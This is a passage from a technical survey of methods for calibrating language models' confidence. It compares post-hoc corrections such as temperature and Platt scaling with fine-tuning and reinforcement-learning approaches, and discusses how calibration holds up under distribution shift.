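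Once rescaled, gpt-oss-20b's stated confidence matched or beat the probe on every dataset. On TriviaQA, for example, its Brier score was 0.081, against 0.103 for the probe. But the model has to reason about its confidence and write it out, whereas the probe takes less compute than generating a single token.

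## The view that the model itself must be trained

A calibrator attached to the last hidden state can only use information that the state already contains. Pretraining shapes that state to predict the next token, and a model can do this well without computing whether a finished answer is true, so the state may lack this information. People who take this view conclude that the layers below must be trained to compute it.

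### Frozen features against low-rank fine-tuning

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) made the central comparison in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. They graded answers from the base and instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B to about 20,000 questions from 16 datasets. They then trained three kinds of predictor on the graded answers.

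The first, a probe, is a small neural network that reads the frozen last-layer features after the model has processed the question and the proposed answer. The second adds LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weight matrices and adds a small trainable correction to some of them. For a matrix M with 4,096 rows and columns, the correction is the product of a 4,096 × 8 matrix B and an 8 × 4,096 matrix A, times a fixed scale s:

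M′ = M + sBA

M has 16.8 million weights, while B and A together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The corrections act inside the model, so they change the last hidden state. The third predictor, LoRA + Prompt, has no separate network and instead prompts the adapted model to say whether the answer is correct, much as P(True) does. In all three cases the original model still writes the answers, and the adapted copy only rates them.

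Training the weights can also damage calibration. Kapoor and colleagues therefore added a penalty for drifting from the original model. It measures the distance between the two models' token distributions, p and q, through their average m:

½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Averaged over the six models, the penalty cut ECE from 0.299 to 0.108. AUROC rose only from 0.702 to 0.716, so the penalty mostly corrected the scale of the confidences, as temperature scaling does.

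The main test was MMLU, in its multiple-choice form and in an open-ended version without the options. On multiple choice, the frozen probe beat the baselines that needed no training, such as the option probability and stated confidence. On open-ended questions it fell short, and good results required training through the model's features. The ECE comparisons already include a temperature fitted on held-out data, so poor scaling alone does not explain the probe's disadvantage. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the open-ended answers, and in a separate check its accuracy estimates differed from human ones by 8.7 percentage points on average, so the labels were noisy for every method.

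The probe also failed to carry over from multiple choice to open-ended questions. LoRA + Prompt, even when trained only on multiple choice, did better on open-ended questions than a probe trained on open-ended answers. It worked about equally well across subjects, although its training data contained almost no social science. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the simpler baselines. More data kept helping, but the gains shrank after about 5,000 answers.

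A harder test used 62 easy programming problems, a kind of task that was not in the training data. The table compares LoRA + Prompt with asking the unadapted model whether its answer is true or false.

| Model | Problems solved | ECE: unadapted | ECE: LoRA + Prompt | AUROC: unadapted | AUROC: LoRA + Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 2 | 0.410 | 0.464 | 0.569 | 0.800 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 | 0.702 | 0.214 | 0.662 | 0.851 |
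| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13 | 0.527 | 0.561 | 0.471 | 0.702 |

Ranking improved for all three models, though LLaMA's AUROC is based on only two correct answers. Calibration improved for one model and got slightly worse for the other two. Training the weights seems to have made the models better at distinguishing working programs from failing ones, without making their confidence reflect how rarely their programs work.

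### What the frozen probe may have learned

Kapoor and colleagues ran two further experiments that bear on why the probe did poorly. In one, they replaced the language model's hidden states with generic sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate network computes to represent the meaning of a text. Classifiers trained on these embeddings did about as well as the probe on open-ended MMLU, for answers by LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B. The probe's performance therefore doesn't require information about the internal state of the model that wrote the answer, since the embeddings contain none.

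In the other experiment, they trained LoRA + Prompt with the real grades but replaced every answer in the training data with a wrong one. A question the model had answered correctly kept its grade of 1, even though the answer shown was wrong. The predictor could therefore learn only which questions the model tends to get right. It matched the probe and did much worse than a predictor trained on the real answers.

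A predictor can score fairly well using only the question. Suppose a model answers 100 questions on each of two topics and gets 80 right on one and 40 on the other. A predictor that uses only the topic assigns confidences of 0.8 and 0.4. Its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.71, but it cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones within a topic. The ablations suggest that the frozen probe relied largely on the question, and that fine-tuning trained the model to assess the answer as well. This is consistent with the same study's finding that one model can learn to predict another's errors.

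These results do not establish that frozen states lack information about the answer. Two classifiers can score equally well for different reasons, and a different probe might have extracted more. The probes that Zhang and colleagues trained on reasoning models became more accurate just before an answer appeared, which knowledge of the question alone would not explain. CCPS is also a direct counterexample to the claim that good calibration requires changing the weights. It leaves the model frozen, yet it was better calibrated throughout than Calibration-Tuning (another name for LoRA + Prompt). Calibration-Tuning did better only at ranking some models' free-form answers, so the case for training is strongest for free-form answers, where Kapoor and colleagues found the probe weakest.

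### Calibration as a goal of reinforcement learning

Kapoor and colleagues train a separate judge. Several methods from 2026 instead train the model that answers, so that its own confidence is calibrated.

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) first asked why ordinary reinforcement learning fails to do this. They used GRPO, a common method that samples a group of responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The model reasons first, then gives its decision as a single token, such as a letter, and that token's probability serves as the confidence.

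GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model already produces. When Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models, the decision token had a probability above 0.99 in at least 94% of them, whether or not the decision was right, so there were almost no cautious responses to reinforce. They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that was taken from another question and led to a different option. The decision changed in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The token's probability thus reflects how clearly the reasoning points to an option, but is weak evidence of whether the reasoning is sound.

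Their remedy exempts the decision token from the GRPO reward and gives it a loss of its own. If the decision is right, the target is a probability of 1 for the chosen option. If it is wrong, the target is an equal probability for every option. For a group of decisions that are right with frequency a among K options, this loss is lowest at a confidence of

a + (1 − a)/K

With two options and a = 0.7, that is 0.85, so even perfect training would leave the model overconfident. ATS has a similar loss but spreads the target over the whole vocabulary, which makes the extra term negligible.

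Yaldiz and colleagues trained on 500 questions from CommonsenseQA and, separately, on 500 prompts from OpenAI Moderation, where the model classifies text as safe or unsafe. To test beyond the training data, they used OpenBookQA (science questions) and XSTest (prompts that test for excessive caution). The table gives accuracy and ECE for Qwen3-8B. Supervised fine-tuning here means training the model to give the right option directly, without reasoning.

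| Test set | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | Calibration-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 81.3%, 0.060 | 83.8%, 0.148 | 82.4%, 0.106 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 88.1%, 0.039 | 88.8%, 0.107 | 88.5%, 0.071 |
| OpenBookQA (new) | 91.8%, 0.043 | 94.4%, 0.049 | 95.6%, 0.018 |
| XSTest (new) | 86.8%, 0.068 | 86.2%, 0.135 | 88.7%, 0.064 |

The new loss gave better calibration than GRPO on every dataset, including the two new ones, with little drop in accuracy. On the datasets used for training, supervised fine-tuning still gave the better calibration. The OpenBookQA result is less impressive than it looks, because a model with 95.6% accuracy would have an ECE of only 0.044 even if it were certain of every answer. Yaldiz and colleagues also chose each model's checkpoint by its performance on the test set, which probably makes all the trained models look better than they are.

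Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, train a model to state its confidence as a number, once before it reasons and once after it answers. The target for the first number is the model's success rate on the question, and the target for the second is whether this particular answer is right. The reward for an attempt with outcome c (1 or 0) and success rate r is

c + f + [1 − (p_before − r)²] + [1 − (p_after − c)²]

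where f is 1 if the response has the required format. The squared terms work like Brier scores. The reward for c discourages the model from giving wrong answers with suitably low confidence.

Finlay and colleagues trained models of 7 and 30 billion parameters on BigMathDigits, a set of mathematics problems with numerical answers. They also tested the models on GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, the last of which is a set of difficult factual questions. The baselines in the table are simplified versions of earlier methods that reward a single stated confidence. The best baseline may differ between the two measures.

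| Model and test set | ECE: plain RL | ECE: best rival | ECE: CALIBER | AUROC: plain RL | AUROC: best rival | AUROC: CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, BigMathDigits | 0.211 | 0.059 | 0.028 | 0.502 | 0.793 | 0.806 |
| 7B, GPQA | 0.609 | 0.127 | 0.093 | 0.503 | 0.622 | 0.585 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.317 | 0.121 | 0.082 | 0.674 | 0.840 | 0.809 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 0.789 | 0.464 | 0.296 | 0.627 | 0.669 | 0.669 |
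| 30B, BigMathDigits | 0.162 | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.528 | 0.811 | 0.797 |
| 30B, GPQA | 0.400 | 0.090 | 0.025 | 0.503 | 0.733 | 0.731 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.418 | 0.119 | 0.111 | 0.509 | 0.868 | 0.857 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 0.942 | 0.374 | 0.399 | 0.506 | 0.683 | 0.673 |

The AUROC for plain reinforcement learning is the best evidence here for training. On mathematics, the confidence those models stated barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and no increasing function of it could have changed this. Training for calibration raised the AUROC to about 0.8, while accuracy was lower than with plain reinforcement learning by 0.9 and 1.6 percentage points. But Finlay and colleagues did not include post-hoc baselines. A probe on the plain model's hidden states might have found the same information, as probes did for other reasoning models on mathematics.

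Matching each number to its own target seems to matter mainly on new tasks. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, the 7B model's ECE on BigMathDigits fell slightly, to 0.024, but ECE rose for both models on the other three datasets. For the 30B model on TriviaQA, it rose from 0.111 to 0.256.

Calibration learned on mathematics transferred poorly to SimpleQA. The 7B model answered 5% of the questions correctly, so always stating 5% confidence would have given a Brier score of 0.048 (lower is better). CALIBER had the best score of the methods, at 0.163.

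### Calibration as part of fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues fitted the Alpaca temperatures that transferred so poorly to multiple-choice questions. Their alternative, CALM, gives every vocabulary item its own multiplier and shift for its logit, and trains these together with LoRA adapters. It is a bilevel method, meaning that one optimization problem sits inside another. The inner problem fits the model's weights to the training answers. The outer one adjusts the multipliers and shifts to increase the entropy of the predictions on held-out inputs:

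−Σₖ p(k) · ln p(k)

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely, so raising it reduces confidence. This step needs no labels, but it also doesn't measure calibration, so it would make an underconfident model's calibration worse. Jin and colleagues chose the learning rates that gave the lowest ECE while keeping accuracy above 80% of its original level, so how far confidence fell still depended partly on graded answers.

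The table gives ECE on multiple-choice questions, first for corrections learned from Alpaca and then for corrections learned from multiple-choice data.

| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature, Alpaca | CALM, Alpaca | Temperature, multiple choice | CALM, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 0.022 | 0.175 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
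| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.059 | 0.086 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 0.056 | 0.253 |

When trained on Alpaca, CALM transferred better than a temperature for three of the four models. With data from the right domain, a temperature calibrated better than CALM in every case, and better than any method trained on Alpaca. CALM's results also varied widely across three training runs for two models, with a mean ECE of 0.110 (standard deviation 0.085) for Llama and 0.149 (standard deviation 0.121) for Mistral.

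Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, try to prevent fine-tuning from damaging calibration instead of repairing it afterwards. They noticed that calibration is best early in fine-tuning. On SciQ, for example, further training of Llama3-8B raised accuracy from 93.0% to 93.4% but also raised ECE from 0.028 to 0.063. Their method, EUA-Cal, keeps a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning or after its first 5 to 15 steps, and adds two terms to the usual loss. The first penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the current predictions from the frozen copy's predictions. The second penalizes their divergence from probabilities based on the frozen copy's last-layer features, which EUA-Cal uses much as KCal does. It averages the features for each answer letter and turns a question's similarity to these averages into probabilities.

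On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, either term alone reduced Llama3-8B's ECE from 0.172 to between 0.07 and 0.08, and using both reduced it to 0.036. The next table compares EUA-Cal with ordinary fine-tuning and with the best of ten other training methods.

| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best rival | EUA-Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | ARC-Challenge | 0.172 | 0.040 | 0.036 |
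| ARC-Easy | ARC-Easy | 0.065 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| SciQ | SciQ | 0.064 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | 0.183 | 0.111 | 0.093 |
| ARC-Easy | SciQ | 0.067 | 0.023 | 0.025 |
| ARC-Easy | CommonsenseQA | 0.254 | 0.161 | 0.125 |

EUA-Cal roughly halved the error on new datasets, but its error of 0.125 on CommonsenseQA is still large. The comparison again includes no temperature scaling or other post-hoc correction. This is a serious gap because the best anchor for ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy was the pretrained model itself, which DACA also uses as its reference to fit a temperature without labels.

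Supervised fine-tuning worsened calibration in the experiments of Xie, Tang and colleagues but improved it in those of Yaldiz and colleagues, probably because the starting models differed. Yaldiz and colleagues began with models that were already extremely overconfident, while the pretrained models used by Xie, Tang and colleagues were much less overconfident.

### The reply from defenders of post-hoc correction

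The simplest objection is that training the model takes more compute. By Jin and colleagues' figures, fitting a temperature to a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters takes less than a minute, while CALM takes about two hours on one A100 GPU and needs more than twice the memory. Each of Kapoor and colleagues' training runs took one to three GPU-days. These are modest amounts for a developer, but each new version of the model needs a new run because adapters fit the weights they were trained with. A temperature needs refitting too, but that takes far less compute.

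Training can also weaken the model's existing abilities. Jin and colleagues found that CALM training on Alpaca lowered average accuracy on five tests of language understanding and common sense from 72.8% to 67.0% for Llama and from 69.0% to 66.9% for Mistral, and hardly changed it for the other two models. Mistral's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions themselves dropped from 59.8% to 51.6%. Temperature scaling avoids this risk. Kapoor and colleagues' approach does too, since the original model still answers, but it requires a second set of weights and another pass through the model for every answer.

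Defenders of post-hoc correction can also point out that it works together with training. Yaldiz and colleagues used part of the OpenAI Moderation dataset to fit Platt scaling and isotonic regression to models trained with GRPO and with their own loss. They then measured ECE on the rest of that dataset and on XSTest.

| Model and test set | GRPO | GRPO, Platt | GRPO, isotonic | Calibration-aware | Calibration-aware, Platt | Calibration-aware, isotonic |
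|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, Moderation | 0.122 | 0.062 | 0.048 | 0.087 | 0.076 | 0.034 |
| 1.7B, XSTest | 0.202 | 0.109 | 0.128 | 0.155 | 0.097 | 0.072 |
| 4B, Moderation | 0.110 | 0.078 | 0.049 | 0.071 | 0.068 | 0.028 |
| 4B, XSTest | 0.122 | 0.049 | 0.110 | 0.089 | 0.057 | 0.039 |
| 8B, Moderation | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.041 | 0.071 | 0.062 | 0.038 |
| 8B, XSTest | 0.135 | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.035 |

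Isotonic regression on the plain GRPO model beat calibration-aware training alone in five of the six rows. Averaged over the rows, ECE was 0.133 for GRPO, 0.089 with the new loss, 0.065 with isotonic regression and 0.041 with both. Combining the two was best in every row except the last. Adding isotonic regression should help somewhat, because the new loss leaves the model overconfident even when it is fully minimized.

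Kapoor and colleagues likewise fit a temperature after training their adapters. They fit it on question-answering data and used the same temperature for the programming problems. The adapted models ranked programs well, but correcting the scale of their confidences would have required a new fit on graded programs.

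## The view that every new setting needs its own data

Some researchers would expect Kapoor and colleagues' temperature, fitted on question answering, to work poorly on programming problems. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, treat calibration as a property of a model on a particular distribution of questions, not of the model itself. On this view, a calibrator records how often answers with a given score were right in one setting. That rate may differ in another, so the remedy is to label some answers there and refit the calibrator.

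### Why good ranking does not secure calibration

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly in one setting and 40% in another. Suppose also that correct answers have the same distribution of scores in both settings, and that wrong answers do too. AUROC depends only on these two distributions, so it is the same in both settings.

The calibration is not the same, as Bayes' rule shows:

odds of being right, given the score = overall odds of being right × likelihood ratio

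The likelihood ratio is how common the score is among right answers divided by how common it is among wrong ones. In the first setting, a calibrated confidence of 0.80 means odds of 0.80/0.20 = 4. The overall odds of a right answer are 0.70/0.30 = 7/3, so the likelihood ratio is 4 ÷ (7/3) = 12/7. By assumption, this ratio stays the same in the second setting, where the overall odds are 0.40/0.60 = 2/3. The new odds are 12/7 × 2/3 = 8/7, or a probability of about 0.53.

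The odds at every other score shrink by the same factor, 2/7. A confidence of 0.95 should become 0.84, and 0.50 should become 0.22. Platt scaling can make this correction by adding ln(2/7), or −1.25, to its intercept and keeping its slope. Temperature scaling can't, because it divides the log-odds of a yes-or-no confidence, which leaves 0.50 unchanged. A temperature of about 10 would bring 0.80 down to 0.53, but it would also bring 0.95 down to 0.57.

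The problem is hard to detect from the model's average confidence. If confidence averages 0.75 on right answers and 0.583 on wrong ones, the overall average is 0.70 in the first setting and 0.65 in the second. It falls by only 5 points while accuracy falls by 30. Every confidence in the second setting is too high, so ECE equals the difference between average confidence and accuracy, 0.25. Afrin and Shihab prove that calibration error can never be smaller than this difference.

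### When the assumption fails

Label shift is the assumption that only the proportion of right answers changes. It fails if the new questions involve common misconceptions, because wrong answers then get higher scores than before. The ranking gets worse, and the true probability that an answer is right at 0.80 can be well below 0.53.

Multiplying the odds by 2/7 can also make a correct calibrator wrong. A model may give fewer high scores on harder questions, while the answers it scores at 0.80 are still right 80% of the time. The original calibrator then needs no adjustment.

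Under a different assumption, covariate shift, each question keeps the same chance of a right answer and only the mix of questions changes. Even then, a calibrator that uses only the score can fail. In the earlier example, a confidence of 0.7 matched the model's accuracy on an equal mix of history and law questions, which it got right 85% and 55% of the time. If law questions make up 80% of the new set, only 61% of the answers are right.

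Afrin and Shihab show that the labelled data can still give the exact loss on the new set if we weight each question by its kind's share of the new set divided by that kind's share of the labelled set. Here the weights are 1.6 for law and 0.4 for history. The method requires accurate weights, and every kind of question in the new set must also appear in the labelled set.

Without such an assumption, unlabelled data from the new setting cannot guarantee good calibration. Afrin and Shihab prove that every method has a calibration error of at least 1/4 in some case. For example, answers with a certain score might be right half the time or all the time in the new setting, with identical questions and scores either way. Any confidence assigned to those answers is then wrong by at least 1/4 in one of the two cases.

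### Corrupted images and unfamiliar questions

Evidence that corrections weaken under shift predates current language models. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues fitted a temperature on clean images and applied it to images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. ECE was low on clean and slightly distorted images but rose significantly as the distortion grew. They ran a similar test on Criteo, a dataset for predicting ad clicks, by randomly replacing some input values.

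The table gives the median and upper quartile of ECE across the altered versions of each dataset. The ensemble averages the predictions of ten networks trained separately.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Temperature | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
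| Criteo, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| Criteo, upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

The old temperature was still better than no correction on images, though far from enough when the distortion was strong, and it made calibration worse on Criteo. These results show that a correction can fail under shift, but they do not show that an outdated correction is usually worse than none.

A recent test on text also found partial transfer. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) fitted a map that replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, then changed the same texts to capital letters. The model's accuracy fell from 68% to 50%, and its average ECE rose from 0.170 to 0.260. The map fitted on the original text lowered the average ECE to 0.169, and a new map fitted on the capitalized text lowered it to 0.116. The original map therefore gave 63% of the improvement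 that the new map gave. For a fine-tuned model in the same test, the share was 38%.

When questions from two settings are mixed, miscalibration also makes the ranking of answers by confidence worse. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a model on SQuAD, where the answer to each question is a span of a given passage, and tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD and one of five other datasets. Answers with a raw probability of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on the others. A system that accepts answers above a fixed probability therefore accepts too many from the unfamiliar datasets.

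Label shift accounts for most of this difference. The model answered 81% of SQuAD questions correctly, but an average of only 39% in the other datasets, so by the odds calculation the 80% should fall to about 37%. The actual figure was higher, probably because the model gave lower probabilities to unfamiliar questions in general, which made 0.6 a relatively high score there.

Kamath and colleagues then trained a calibrator that took the five highest probabilities, passage length and answer length as inputs. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from one outside dataset, and tested it on a mix that included a different outside dataset. While keeping 80% accuracy, the system could answer 48.2% of the questions using the raw probability, 53.7% using a calibrator trained only on SQuAD, and 56.1% using the calibrator trained on both datasets.

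The outside data therefore added only 2.4 points, and their value depended on how similar the datasets were. TriviaQA and SearchQA both use web snippets as passages, and data from either one improved results on the other. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. When Kamath and colleagues used data from the target dataset, retraining the question-answering model on it worked better than training the calibrator on it. This supports the view that the model itself must be trained.

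### What a random test split hides

A common way to test a calibrator is to split one dataset at random, fit the calibrator on one part and test it on the other. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, show that this can be misleading. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. They used 20 copies of a model, each fine-tuned to keep a different word secret, and had four oracles try to name each copy's word from its activations. Different combinations of prompts gave 300 cases for each word.

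They fitted temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration, a three-parameter relative of Platt scaling. They divided the cases at random in one test, and in the other they fitted the calibrators on ten words and tested them on the other ten. The table gives the ECE for two scores: a confidence that the oracle writes as a number, and the share of 20 sampled answers that agree. The uncorrected figures are for the ten test words.

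| Oracle | Written number: Platt, random split | Written number: Platt, split by word | Agreement: uncorrected | Agreement: Platt, random split | Agreement: Platt, split by word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.009 | 0.219 | 0.061 | 0.024 | 0.094 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.017 | 0.035 | 0.145 | 0.027 | 0.012 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.013 | 0.139 | 0.225 | 0.010 | 0.099 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.009 | 0.110 | 0.123 | 0.020 | 0.035 |

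The written confidence is nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.53. Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration still brought its ECE below 0.02 on the random split. Temperature scaling left an ECE of 0.23 to 0.46, partly because the oracles were right less than half the time and temperature scaling cannot lower a confidence of nearly 1 to below 0.5.

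The other three calibrators succeed by returning roughly the overall accuracy for every case. That accuracy is almost the same in two random halves of the data but can differ between two sets of words. Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" in almost every case, so its uncorrected ECE is roughly its error rate. This puts its accuracy at about 15% on the ten test words and 29% on the ten words used in fitting. The difference of 0.14 is the ECE that remains after Platt scaling.

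The size of the penalty depends on how the words are divided. For Qwen3.6-27B, the two sets happened to be about equally hard, so the written number's ECE rose only to 0.035. Torrielli and colleagues used one division, and a different one could have given quite different results. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy on individual words ranged from 12% to 83%.

Platt scaling cut the ECE of Qwen3-8B's agreement score from 0.067 to 0.024 on the random split but raised it from 0.061 to 0.094 on new words, so the choice of split would have changed the decision about whether to use it. A random split shows how a calibrator performs on more cases about the same words, passages or topics. Testing it on new ones requires keeping whole groups out of the fitting data.

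### How many labels are enough?

The case for labelling data in each new setting is strongest if a few labels suffice. Afrin and Shihab tested 13 language-model judges on eight domains, including mathematics, code and summaries, with 40 answers per domain. Each judge output a probability that another model's answer was right. A Platt curve fitted on one domain and applied to another had a harm rate of 0.34, compared with 0.09 for a temperature fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new domain.

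This comparison changes both the source of the labels and the type of calibrator, so it does not isolate the value of labels from the new domain. The original confidences were also easy to improve. In the main set of transfers, their average Brier score was 0.414, while a constant confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25. A temperature high enough to push all the confidences towards 0.5 would often have improved the score.

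Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, found the opposite when the original confidences were better calibrated. Fitting a temperature to 20 labelled answers raised the ECE of PaLM2-Large on MMLU from 0.063 to 0.079. Sampling error can explain this. If 80% of answers are right, an accuracy estimated from 20 of them has a standard error of 0.09, which is larger than the original ECE of 0.063. Li and colleagues also chose the temperature that minimized ECE on the 20 answers, and ECE is very noisy with so little data.

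A few labels therefore help when the error is large but can do harm when it is small. Similarly, *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of probes on video-language models, found that using labels from the new setting helped only when the base rate had changed and otherwise slightly reduced accuracy.

The difference in accuracy between two domains was a poor predictor of whether a correction would fail for Afrin and Shihab's judges. Its correlation with failure was only 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero. They also built a formal test that rejects a calibrator when its error must exceed a set tolerance, but even with 1,024 labels, the test had only a 13% chance of detecting a failure. Labels were more useful for fitting a new calibrator than for testing the old one.

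### The reply: learning from unlabelled data

Labels are often missing where confidence matters most. Torrielli and colleagues give the example of an auditor looking for a hidden objective in a model. The auditor does not know the objective in advance and has no examples of it on which to fit a calibrator.

Labels from the target setting also go out of date. The questions people send to an online service can change with the season or the news, so labels collected last month may not represent the questions it receives now. Even with labels from the target setting, anyone who fits a calibrator has to assume that future data will resemble the labelled data in some way.

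One can assume that the mix of questions will change but accuracy within each group will not. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) starts from a method that uses labelled data to choose a confidence threshold, so that the error rate among accepted answers stays below a limit with high probability. When the mix of groups changed, the error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Setting separate thresholds by subject and difficulty removed the violations for two models on ARC-Challenge, but the share of questions answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

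Another approach is to train a model on many labelled tasks so that it can correct confidence on a new task using only that task's questions. Thermometer does this with hidden states. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to do it from the text of 20 unlabelled questions. To train it, they mixed labelled domains into 20,000 artificial sets, where one set might be 80% biology and 20% history. For each set, the model learned to predict the share of correct answers among those above each of ten confidence levels.

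Subtraction turns these predictions into a calibrator. Suppose 100 answers have a confidence above 0.7, with a predicted accuracy of 84%, and 60 of them have a confidence above 0.8, with a predicted accuracy of 90%. That implies 84 right answers in the first group and 54 in the second, so the 40 answers between 0.7 and 0.8 should include 30 right ones. Their corrected confidence is 30/40, or 0.75.

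The table gives the average ECE on MMLU and on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, in 15 languages.

| Model and dataset | Uncorrected | One temperature for all domains | Temperature from 20 labelled answers | Prediction from 20 unlabelled questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM2-Large, XNLI | 0.059 | 0.057 | 0.094 | 0.045 |
| PaLM2-Large, MMLU | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.079 | 0.053 |
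| LLaMA-65B, MMLU | 0.109 | 0.099 | 0.120 | 0.074 |

The unlabelled questions were more useful than the 20 labelled answers in every row, because the model had been trained on thousands of labels from other sets. The improvement over a shared temperature is 16% for PaLM2-Large on MMLU and 25% for LLaMA-65B. However, most of the test sets were new mixtures of domains the model had seen in training.

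Li and colleagues also kept 10 of XNLI's 150 combinations of genre and language out of training. They tested whether each method could find a threshold on these combinations above which at least 90% of answers were right. Their method succeeded on 74% of the sets, compared with 63% for a single curve fitted on all the training data and 43% for a curve fitted on 20 labelled answers. This is evidence that the method transfers to new genres and languages, but the task was the same.

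A simple correction sometimes works on a new dataset without adjustment. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) fitted Platt curves on each of three datasets and applied them to the other two. Calibration improved for every pair, and a curve from another dataset occasionally did better than one fitted on the target dataset. This happened when the target's confidences were only slightly off, so its own labels gave little information about how to correct them.

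One can also fit a calibrator to the new setting's own questions without labels. Zollo and colleagues do this with BASC, which uses matches between pairs of sampled answers. They guarantee, without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution, that the calibration error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/6) · √(ln n), up to a constant, as the number of questions n grows, so halving this bound takes more than 64 times as many questions.

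The guarantee concerns not correctness but self-consistency, the chance that another sampled answer would match the first. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a self-consistency of 1. The guarantee also holds only when the fitting and test questions come from the same distribution.

Zollo and colleagues fitted BASC on some languages and tested it on others, using the multilingual mathematics dataset PolyMath. They also transferred it between PolyMath and GSM8K, and among three question-answering datasets. One version of BASC recalibrates the average token probability, while the other first trains a predictor of agreement on the last hidden state. The table gives the average ECE.

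| Shift | Raw token probability | BASC on token probability | BASC on hidden state | Agreement among 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between languages | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.076 | 0.045 |
| Between mathematics datasets | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 | 0.035 |
| Between question-answering datasets | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 | 0.141 |

Agreement among 100 samples had the lowest error throughout. It uses no fitted calibrator that could go out of date, but it requires generating 100 extra answers to every question.

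Without a shift, the two versions of BASC had nearly the same ECE on mathematics, 0.045 with token probability and 0.046 with the hidden state. Moving to another mathematics dataset tripled the token-probability version's ECE and doubled the hidden-state version's. On question answering, the token-probability version was better without a shift (0.094 against 0.119) but worse with one. Using the hidden state therefore seems to have made the correction more robust, although on the new mathematics datasets that version's Brier score of 0.126 was no real improvement on the raw probability's 0.127.

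## Do hidden states add to what the output already shows?

BASC transferred somewhat better when it used the hidden state than when it used token probability. But this compares thousands of numbers with a single average, which omits much of the information in the output. Whether hidden states add anything depends on how much of the output is included in the comparison and on which layer the hidden state comes from.

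### The last hidden state and the full set of logits

In the toy model from the first section, the three output probabilities determine the whole hidden state. The logits for "Paris", "Rome" and "Berlin" are h₁ + h₂, h₁ and h₂, so the hidden state (2, 1) gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so we can recover h₂ ≈ ln(0.67/0.24) ≈ 1 and h₁ ≈ ln(0.67/0.09) ≈ 2.

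Real models have far more equations than unknowns. Qwen3-1.7B has 2,048 hidden dimensions and about 152,000 tokens, according to Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. If no column of the output matrix W is a combination of the others, so that W has full column rank, the logits z determine h:

h = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀz

The output probabilities determine the logits z only up to an additive constant, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. This limits recovery of the hidden state h only if moving h in some direction raises every logit equally. In that case, the probabilities don't determine h's position along that direction, but the rest of h can still be recovered.

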